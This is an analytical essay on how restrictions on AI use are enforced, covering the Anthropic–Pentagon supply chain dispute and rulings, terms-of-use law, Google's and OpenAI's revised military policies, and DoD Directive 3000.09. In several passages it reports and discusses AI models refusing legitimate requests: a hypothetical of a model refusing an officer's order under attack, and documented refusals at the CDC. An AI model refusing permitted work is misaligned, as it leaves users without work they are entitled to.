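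The rules on termination also favour the government, which can end a standard contract "for convenience", even if the contractor has not breached it, as long as it pays for the work done and certain costs. The contractor normally has no matching right, though it may stop work at its own risk if the government commits a serious enough breach. Even a contractor that has negotiated a right to terminate may not be able to use it in practice. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told commanders to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until it had a replacement, because the commanders depended on it so heavily.

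Other transaction agreements, such as the two-year prototype deal that Anthropic signed in July 2025, are outside the Contract Disputes Act. The parties may copy the Act's procedures or write their own. A developer could therefore negotiate better terms than the standard rules offer, such as a right to suspend one named use or an arbitrator with security clearance who must rule within two days. The parties may also leave disputes out of the agreement, and the developer would then have no procedure to use. OpenAI has not identified which type of agreement it signed, so outsiders can't tell what it could do about a breach besides relying on its safety stack.

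Even the safety stack's contractual standing is uncertain. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if the stack blocked a use that "any lawful use" permits. Altman seemed to rely on goodwill when he told OpenAI staff that he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

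An integrator between the developer and the user further divides the rights to enforce a restriction. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Claude reached the Pentagon through partner companies' platforms, and those partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. If a military analyst had broken the policy, Anthropic's most obvious claim would have been against the partner, which might have done nothing wrong. The partner could have had a claim against the Pentagon only if it had written the same limit into its own contract. Anthropic could have threatened to cut the partner off, but carrying out the threat would also have taken Claude away from everyone using the platform properly.

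Anthropic could not block or suspend use. According to the same order, Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't intervene. The court called the two exceptions "a purely contractual limit".

### The mirage of terms of use

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley note that users constantly break developers' terms for the general public. Developers had suspended accounts, but none had sought damages or an injunction in court. Henderson and Lemley suspect that this is because the developers would have a poor case.

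Copyright would give the developer a stronger claim than contract if it applied. Someone who copies software outside the limits of its licence may infringe copyright, and the owner can seek an injunction even against people who never agreed to the licence. But copyright protects human expression, and a model's weights are set by an optimisation algorithm, while its outputs are generated by the model. Henderson and Lemley think copyright mostly covers neither the weights nor the outputs. If they are right, it is unclear whether the developer owns anything to license.

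A later case supports them on outputs. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court held that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The court did not decide how much a person must contribute when working with an AI system, and it had no reason to consider weights.

That leaves contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. Somebody who gets a model's weights from a friend may never have seen the licence. Even if a user clicked "accept", the developer has to show a loss, which is hard if it gave the model away.

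Contract claims can also fail because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are too similar to copyright claims. Courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that banned commercial use of telephone listings, although copyright didn't protect the listings. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court rejected a claim by a lyrics website whose terms banned commercial copying. Henderson and Lemley think the recent trend toward rejecting these claims may hurt developers, especially those whose terms forbid building competing models. A ban on using a model to harass people should be more likely to survive, since copyright law doesn't protect against harassment.

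They also find limited help in the federal statutes against computer break-ins and against bypassing technical locks. Microsoft has since had some success with both. In December 2024 it sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get around the safeguards on its hosted OpenAI models and generate harmful images, and a court let it seize a website that the group relied on. So a provider can do more than suspend accounts. But that case depended largely on the theft, whereas the letting agent pays for an account and types questions into it, which is very different from breaking in.

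Henderson and Lemley don't think stronger terms are the answer, because the same terms often forbid research or competition. The two would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI are bad enough to ban. That is reasonable, but it leaves developers little they can do about misuse until a legislature acts.

Their argument is also weaker for negotiated contracts. A hospital that signs a contract and pays for a hosted model has clearly agreed to the terms, and the parties can set in advance the sum owed for a breach. With any hosted model, the developer can suspend the customer's account and leave the customer to decide whether to sue. With open weights there is no account to suspend, so unless the developer can win in court, C in the deterrence condition is close to zero and even perfect detection wouldn't help.

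### The government excludes Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over the company's refusal to remove two restrictions, and nobody accused the Pentagon of breaking one. The Pentagon's response still affects enforcement, because other suppliers now know what it can do to a company that insists on its terms.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a statute on essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on the 26th.

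The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would bar a bakery that sells bread to an army base from paying for Claude to do its accounts. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it.

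On 3 March Hegseth made formal determinations under two different statutes. An article in Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these authorities, in September 2025. News reports often run the two designations together, but they have different definitions and went to different courts:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
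| What kind | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Effect | The court set the designation aside | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands |

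### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims.

Lin held that § 3252 is about covert acts, and that a supplier who openly argues over contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage. The government had also skipped steps. Its records contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, which the statute requires the Secretary to consider. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Anthropic had no chance to answer the allegations before the government acted on them.

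Lin also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin thought Michael's "very close" email, sent the day after Hegseth signed the determination, was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

The government conceded that Hegseth's ban on commercial activity had no statutory basis and did not try to defend it. Its lawyers had already read the designation itself narrowly. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

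*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the final order permanently blocks the challenged measures but leaves the Pentagon free to switch to another supplier. The order therefore protects Anthropic from punishment beyond the loss of a customer, but gives it no way to make the Pentagon accept its two exceptions. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

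### The appeals ruling

Anthropic had to challenge the § 4713 designation separately because Congress requires those challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit. That court declined to suspend the designation in April (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). It upheld the designation in September.

The outcome depended on the broader definition in § 4713. In the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admittedly "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent some tasks, and that these restrictions had stopped government users more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when needed.

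The majority counted this as a risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court as accepting that Anthropic has "noble intentions" but holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

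It did disagree with her about the government's motive. In the extract published as Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the Pentagon had given it a $200 million contract anyway. The Pentagon acted only after the company refused a contract term. This is good evidence that the refusal set off the exclusion, but weaker evidence that publicity played no part, because the final refusal was a public statement.

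Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on statutory grounds and did not decide the free speech question. As Bot Mutiny reports, she argued that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, so it should mean something similarly subversive and deceptive. On her reading, Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

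Henderson's reading seems more natural. If a homeowner's insurance covers damage from anyone who "vandalises, sabotages or otherwise interferes with" the boiler, few people would think that includes a plumber who declined the job. The majority could reply that Congress presumably meant something by writing "any person" where the earlier statute has "an adversary", but that phrase concerns who creates the risk and doesn't settle what they have to do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's words point to a different set of threats.

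On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The industry association CCIA makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Krumins and Ligon's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain in the meantime.

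### Could a supplier disable the tool mid-operation?

Michael's 2 March memo for the Pentagon warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On 17 March he told the California court that such interference was "reasonably likely". His next declaration, a week later, dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of Claude.

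He had good reason to drop it. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that it can't alter a deployed model, and Lin concluded that the fear of a mid-operation shutdown was "entirely unfounded".

A model can fail its users without any intervention by its developer. Suppose a model passes two thousand test prompts. Then a ship's officer under missile attack phrases an order in an unusual way, and the model refuses because the order resembles something its training discouraged. The officer is no better off than if the developer had intervened that day. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly. Anthropic argued that it has no kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon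 can't keep using the old one forever.

Michael also complained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, since the use would otherwise be forbidden. But the complaint deserves some sympathy, because an officer with ninety seconds to decide might not have time to call.

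People on both sides of the lawsuits take reliability seriously. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". The Lawfare article, which argued that the designation went beyond the statute, acknowledged that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues".

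This risk isn't specific to Anthropic, which is a problem for the Pentagon. Every developer trains its models to refuse some things, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The best-documented refusals were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the disputed operation abroad. More testing or a second supplier would also have reduced the risk. The majority held that the Secretary could make "a clean break" without examining every use of Claude by every contractor. That may be a correct reading of the statute, but it doesn't show that the break was needed.

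### Is the power to enforce a reason for exclusion?

The Pentagon signed with OpenAI within hours of announcing the measures against Anthropic, even though OpenAI's safety stack gives it, on paper, far more power to interfere with military use than Anthropic had. This is evidence against reading the D.C. Circuit's ruling to mean that the more power a supplier has to enforce its restrictions, the more likely the government is to exclude it.

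Power over the model can't have been the whole reason, then. Anthropic's refusal to sign fits the timing better. The company had kept its limits for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a top secret facility clearance, and the dispute began when the Pentagon demanded that it remove them. But the government undercut this explanation in California, where it said it feared changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took that as a concession that signing would not have saved Anthropic, though OpenAI's experience suggests that signing does help.

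Most likely, the refusal set off the exclusion, Anthropic's influence over its models supplied the legal ground, and the public quarrel made the exclusion much harsher, since no military need explains an order to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Every developer that trains its own models has such influence over them, so on the majority's reading a Secretary could use the same ground against any developer that does so. OpenAI may avoid similar treatment as long as its safety stack never blocks anything the Pentagon badly wants.

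Anthropic estimated that if the measures took full effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. A supplier that could lose that much by insisting on a clause in a $200 million contract is less likely to complain about a breach. This lowers q in the deterrence condition and makes it easier for the Pentagon to ignore a restriction, even if its officials never intend to threaten anyone.

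The ability to enforce a restriction can also weaken a supplier's legal defence. Anthropic did well in California partly because it could show that it had no way to see what the Pentagon did with Claude or to stop it. A supplier that could effectively block forbidden uses would have found it much harder to prove that it couldn't disrupt an operation.

Some remedies would meet the Pentagon's concern and still have some force. A contract could forbid the supplier to change or withdraw a model during an operation, but require the department to give its logs to a cleared arbitrator afterwards. The arbitrator could then end the licence for the office that broke the limit without affecting anyone else's access. This wouldn't help the people affected by the first breach, but it could prevent later ones. The Pentagon would have to agree to these terms, however, and under the September ruling it may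 exclude a supplier that refuses to sign without them.

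## Company AI principles and usage policies that the company can rewrite

A developer can change its own principles or usage policy without anyone's consent. OpenAI deleted a published ban on military use in January 2024, and Google deleted its exclusions for weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Changing a negotiated contract requires both sides' consent, which is why the Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to drop its two exceptions.

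A company usually has no legal duty to anyone to keep its AI principles. When it announces on its website what it will not build, readers sign nothing and give nothing in return, so they generally have no contract to enforce. Consumer protection law may penalise a company for misleading the public, but it doesn't give anyone the right to make the company keep its principles.

Usage policies carry more weight because customers agree to them. The developer's terms of service require customers to follow the policy, which makes it part of the contract even though it is on a separate web page. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. The terms normally refer to the current version of the policy, so the developer can change what the contract requires by rewriting the policy.

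OpenAI's usage policy binds its customers, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to keep its rules or enforce them. Suppose a school builds a tutoring tool on OpenAI's models. The policy currently forbids customers to infer people's emotions in educational settings, except for medical or safety reasons, so the school may not use the model to score how bored each pupil sounds. If OpenAI deleted that rule, the school could start scoring pupils. If OpenAI instead banned marking essays, the school would have to stop using the tool for marking or switch suppliers, and parents would have no say in either change.

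### Google's 2018 list

In 2018 Google was a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. After thousands of employees protested, the company decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They included four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

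- technologies likely to cause overall harm, with an allowance for risky ones whose benefits "substantially outweigh the risks"
- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injuring them
- surveillance technologies that breach "internationally accepted norms"
- anything with a purpose contrary to "widely accepted principles" of human rights and international law

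Google added that it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue.

The weapons item forbade much that the law allows, since making weapons is a lawful business. How much it forbade depended on the phrase "principal purpose", and Fortune (2018) pointed out at the time that it was unclear which weapons the phrase covered. A guided missile is clearly covered. But suppose Google supplied software that marks vehicles in drone video, and an officer used the marks to choose what to bomb. Google could argue that the software's principal purpose is to find vehicles, and that it doesn't "directly" facilitate injury because the officer decides whether to strike. A critic would answer that an air force pays to have vehicles marked because it wants to hit some of them. Maven did something close to this, so the list didn't clearly rule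 out the project that had prompted it.

General-purpose models make the phrase even harder to apply. A model that both drafts emails and ranks military targets does not have injury as its principal purpose, so a lawyer could argue that even the 2018 list would have permitted Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. The words "or implementation" weaken that argument, because they seem to cover how a technology is used. That is probably the better reading, but Google would have decided which reading applied.

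Google didn't specify which "internationally accepted norms" for surveillance it meant. If a norm is whatever most governments do, bulk data collection may not violate one, since many powerful states practise it. If the norms come from human rights treaties, which protect people from arbitrary interference with their privacy, a lot of bulk collection probably does violate them. In the San Antonio project, a military command profiles the owners of two hundred phones from purchased location data. That could be acceptable under the first interpretation, but it would probably violate the treaty norms because nobody had suspected those people of anything.

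Under the first reading, the norms that the restriction refers to can also change. As more governments buy location data, the practice becomes more accepted, so Google's customers could loosen Google's restriction by doing more of what it was supposed to prevent. Fortune noted that the United States was already rewriting many norms in 2018.

The item on international law added less to what was already forbidden. But because international law mostly binds states, a company that promises to respect its principles takes on a commitment it mostly didn't have before.

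Nobody outside Google could enforce the list, but it still seems to have affected what the company did. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner credits it for Google's 2018 decision to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract. Employees can cite a written exclusion in a meeting even if no court would consider it.

### The removal in February 2025

A later copy of the list ended with Google's warning that the list "may evolve". On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles and dropped all four exclusions. Fortune (2025) reported that the weapons and surveillance wording was gone, but Google's announcement, *Responsible AI*, does not mention either exclusion.

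The announcement does give reasons for an update. AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, bodies such as the G7 had published common frameworks for it, and there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", which Google thought democracies should win. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a co-author of the post, gave another reason in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that many companies had capable models and that "a lot of that is commoditized now".

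The competition argument has some force, because if the Pentagon can buy an equivalent model elsewhere, Google's refusal loses it revenue but changes little else. But a year later a senior official admitted that Anthropic's rivals were "just behind" for specialised government work, which suggests the best models were not yet interchangeable. The common frameworks are a weaker reason. Google names none that rules out work on weapons, so they don't replace what it deleted.

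Hassabis also told Axios that "our values and our intent has not changed". This is partly fair. The 2018 principles already included a test of whether a project's benefits would substantially exceed its risks, and Google's *Our AI Principles* still include it. But the 2018 principles also had exclusions. An executive who believed that a weapons contract would do more good than harm still had to turn it down or get the principles changed. Now the executive can approve it. Turner argues in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that a principle is something you commit to beforehand so that you can't talk yourself out of it later, and nobody can violate a principle of deciding each case as it comes up.

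The remaining commitments mostly defer to the law. Google still promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law, and it points to terms of use that prohibit "illegal use of our services". Five months after the change, Google signed one of the Pentagon's four prototype agreements. Biddle found that all four agreements list intelligence analysis and "autonomous systems" among the areas for which the companies would refine their models. The 2025 wording was still online in late September 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives company policies.

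Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. Transformer quotes Hassabis as saying that the acquisition agreement ruled out any use of DeepMind's technology "for military or intelligence purposes". This was stronger than a principle because it was a contract term, which Google presumably couldn't delete alone. But the founders were the people best placed to enforce it, and they had sold the company and gone to work for Google.

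### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

OpenAI's limit was in its usage policy, so it was part of the company's agreements with customers. The policy has changed several times:

| Version | What OpenAI forbade | What was open to a military customer |
|---|---|---|
| Until January 2024 | Activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | Little, though office work was arguable |
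| From 10 January 2024 | Harming people, with "develop or use weapons" as an example | Most work that didn't involve weapons, injury, destruction or hacking |
| From October 2025 | National security or intelligence use without OpenAI's approval | Whatever OpenAI approved |
| From 20 November 2026 | Weapons development, procurement or use, and any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use without approval | Whatever OpenAI approves under its national security principles |

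The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the first change, which OpenAI had not announced. OpenAI replied that it wanted a clearer, more readable policy and hoped to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Army Technology quotes a company statement that it "was not clear" whether the old ban on military use would have allowed such projects.

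The old wording was unclear. OpenAI had listed "military and warfare" as an example of physically dangerous activity, and looking for bugs in open-source software isn't dangerous in that way. But OpenAI could have fixed this with an exception for defensive cybersecurity. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that the move from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left room to support military operations. For example, a model could schedule the flights that carry bombs to an airbase without developing or using a weapon in the narrow sense.

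It is hard to know how much the deletion changed in practice, because OpenAI had declined the year before to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon.

OpenAI's current text is stricter than the 2024 version for most customers. A hobbyist, for example, may not use the service to help arm a drone. But a defence ministry can ask for approval, and OpenAI states in its principles that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed". OpenAI also does not require a person to decide on every action the system takes, provided that people have made informed decisions about matters such as the type of target, the area and the length of time. A drone that may attack any tank within a ten-kilometre square for one hour might therefore be allowed, although OpenAI promises heightened scrutiny of such systems.

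Whether it would pass depends on the "case law" that OpenAI expects to build from its own decisions. The company promises to share these precedents internally, as far as secrecy allows, but does not promise to publish them. Outsiders may therefore be able to read the rule but not the decisions that give "appropriate human judgment" its meaning.

### When a private contract overrides the public policy

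A large customer's agreement can consist of a negotiated contract, the developer's standard terms and the developer's usage policy. These may conflict, so lawyers often include an order-of-precedence clause that ranks them. If the contract allows "any lawful use" and ranks above a usage policy that bans weapons work, the customer may do lawful weapons work. If the policy ranks higher, the ban applies unless the developer removes it from the policy.

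Without a ranking, the outcome is less predictable. American courts tend to prefer specific terms to general ones, and negotiated terms to standard ones. These preferences conflict here because the weapons ban is specific but standard, while "any lawful use" is negotiated but general.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to make exceptions for government customers. OpenAI's exceptions apply only to the approved use and conditions and "may require written terms". A customer's agreement can also override OpenAI's policy by expressly permitting a use, but only for the rules on training other models, so a military customer presumably has to rely on an exception.

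A contract can also leave the policy in place but take away the means of enforcing it. In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud computing to Israeli public bodies. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the contract barred both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government entities. Yet Google told TIME that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy.

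Both statements can be true. Suppose a ministry uses Google's cloud for something the acceptable use policy forbids. Google could complain and might be able to block that use. But if it suspended the ministry's account, it would be denying its services to a particular government entity. Microsoft cut off some of Unit 8200's services in 2025, which might have broken its contract if it had agreed to the same term. Google may have negotiated an exception for customers that breach the policy, or a clause that gives the policy precedence, but its statement to TIME mentions neither.

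Google also said that the Nimbus work "is not directed at" military, classified or highly sensitive tasks involving weapons or intelligence. Like "is not intended for" in Google's reported Pentagon terms, this phrase describes an aim and forbids nothing. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Nimbus supplies AI tools to Israel's military and its leading weapons manufacturers.

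### Why let companies revise their own rules?

Companies that write rules for a new technology will get some of them wrong, and if they could never correct a rule, they would probably write fewer and vaguer ones. In February 2021, for example, OpenAI "clarified the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators", a rule that few people today would want to be permanent in every contract. Revision can also make a policy stricter. The latest version of OpenAI's policy requires approval for law enforcement use, whereas the one from autumn 2025 mentioned only national security and intelligence.

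Competition also gives companies a reason to keep the ability to withdraw a restriction. A company that binds itself permanently when its rivals don't may lose the business while the forbidden use goes ahead on another company's model. Developers face the same pressure over responsible scaling commitments. But competition doesn't explain why a company should withdraw a restriction without telling anybody.

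Silence matters because criticism is the main penalty for deleting a published rule, and people can't criticise a deletion they haven't noticed. OpenAI's changelog says the January 2024 revision made the policies "clearer" and gave "more service-specific guidance", but doesn't mention the military. Google's 2025 post was no more informative. Journalists noticed both deletions quickly, but neither company reversed them. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) recalls that Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned Google's change, which Google kept.

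A company could make its rules harder to revise without giving up the right to revise them. It could publish the deleted wording with its reasons, wait ninety days before the change takes effect, and keep the old rule for contracts already signed. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a similar provision in Turner's proposed framework for Google, under which the company could not dissolve its contract review body without giving advance notice and disclosing the body's outstanding findings of non-compliance. Turner included this because Google had weakened the 2018 principles so quietly.

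### Employee protests in 2018 and 2026

Employees can leave as well as criticise. More than 4,600 Google employees signed the 2018 petition against Maven, according to TechSpot, and several resigned. Google gave up the contract and published its list of exclusions.

The April 2026 letter against the classified Pentagon agreement began with about 600 signatures and had about a thousand by early May, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan. Google signed the agreement anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that by August several employees had publicly said they resigned over the agreement. The research engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October, but Google has kept the agreement despite the letter and the resignations.

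The second protest was much smaller, but other things had changed too. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs had weakened their bargaining position. One who had resigned over Maven said that Google had since made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Some staff didn't know about the agreement, because Google never announced it internally. Google also risked more by giving in to the protesters. In 2018 it risked mainly its military business, but by April 2026 it had seen the government try to exclude Anthropic from far more than one contract.

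Turner had expected Google to ignore a hundred departing engineers but thought one irreplaceable person might have more influence. That person was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. *Why I left Google DeepMind* reports that Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic but stayed when Google made its own deal. Dean left in August, but no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon.

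The two protests were eight years apart, so comparing them gives only weak evidence. OpenAI is a better comparison because it faced the same government and much the same job market as Google in the spring of 2026, but amended its deal after the backlash. Sam Altman apologised for the deal, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic". OpenAI's critics had published clauses to criticise and the support of a customer boycott, whereas Google published no clauses and its deal got much less attention. Staff pressure seems to work better when the terms are public and customers join in, though at OpenAI it won only an amendment containing the doubtful qualifier "intentionally".

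The Maven protest's one lasting effect was on the Pentagon. *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes a March 2026 New York Times report which found that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the 2018 contract. The brief that Dean and others signed added to their worry that the company "could bow out again". Their worry may have delayed the agreement, and it also gave Google a commercial reason to show that it no longer yields to its staff.

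Former employees can press a company only if they are free to speak. Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, she could never criticise Google, according to a Chinese account of the interview, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026). Breese reports that Liguori has since helped force a reversal on gagging former staff.

Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind backed a bid for recognition, which would cover about 1,000 London staff. Google replied that the process was at an early stage and that there had been no vote to unionise among employees generally. The workers want Google to restore its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

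If Google put the pledge back on its website, it could delete the pledge again. A right to refuse in each engineer's employment contract would be harder to take away, since Google would normally need the engineer's agreement to change it. The engineer would also have standing to complain, which the public never had under the 2018 list. But the right would cover only that engineer's future work, and the Pentagon could keep using the models Google had already supplied.

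## Government directives on AI use

Governments restrict their own use of AI mainly through directives, which an executive body issues to its own staff. A president can issue one to the whole executive branch, and a deputy secretary can issue one to a single department. Unlike the principles on a company's website, a directive is an order, and staff who disobey it can lose their jobs. But the body that issues it can usually define its terms, grant waivers, check compliance and repeal it.

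A directive restricts junior staff much more than the leader who issues it. If a police chief orders officers to get a captain's approval before they use face recognition, a sergeant who skips that step has broken a rule that someone else wrote and can enforce, but the chief can sign a new order and run the search the same day.

People outside the government can rarely enforce a directive. Presidential orders typically end with a paragraph stating that they give nobody a right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States. Courts sometimes make an agency follow its own regulations, but they are more reluctant to enforce purely internal rules. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), an IRS agent had recorded conversations with a taxpayer without the approval that the IRS manual required. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the recordings because neither the Constitution nor any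 statute required the approval.

### Does Directive 3000.09 ban autonomous weapons?

The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It neither bans these weapons nor requires a person to approve every strike, though people often describe it in one of those ways. When the current version came out, Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) pointed out that it did not forbid developing or deploying them. Warren adds that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war.

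The directive requires senior officials to approve some weapons. It also requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines "operating state" and "state transition matrix", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment".

Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that the standard requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual human control. Launching a weapon that then picks its own targets can therefore satisfy the standard.

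The directive covers, for example, a drone that circles over a valley for an hour and dives on any tank of a certain model. It applies because the drone is armed and isn't one of the excluded items, such as mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

The next step is to decide whether the drone is autonomous. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks would count as a specific target group, but this operator selected only a model of tank, so the drone is autonomous. It would be semi-autonomous if the operator had picked out four tanks on a hillside and the drone could attack only those, even if software had found the tanks, ranked them and timed the shot.

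This definition matters for language models because their best-known military use is to propose targets. If a model gives an officer a ranked list of targets and the officer chooses from it, the weapon that carries out the strike can still count as semi-autonomous. The directive sets no minimum time for the choice. It also does not apply to a model that is not part of a weapon system.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

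Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review. Neither do three kinds of autonomous weapon:

- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on deployment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming a drone's radio

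All three exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, not people. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would normally qualify. The tank-hunting drone would not, because it attacks rather than defends.

Three officials must therefore approve the drone before formal development, and three must approve it before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved at both stages, joined by the under secretary for research for development and the under secretary for acquisition for fielding. Before development, the officials must verify that the drone is designed to stay within the time and area its commander intends, and to stop or ask an operator if it can't. They must also check that the plan accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target, and that lawyers have done a preliminary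 review.

Before the Army fields the drone, officials need results from tests under realistic conditions, including an enemy who tries to fool the system. The developers must also show that they can reprogram the drone quickly if it does something unintended. If the Army later wants the drone to hunt trucks in a city, the new targets and surroundings may differ enough to require another full review.

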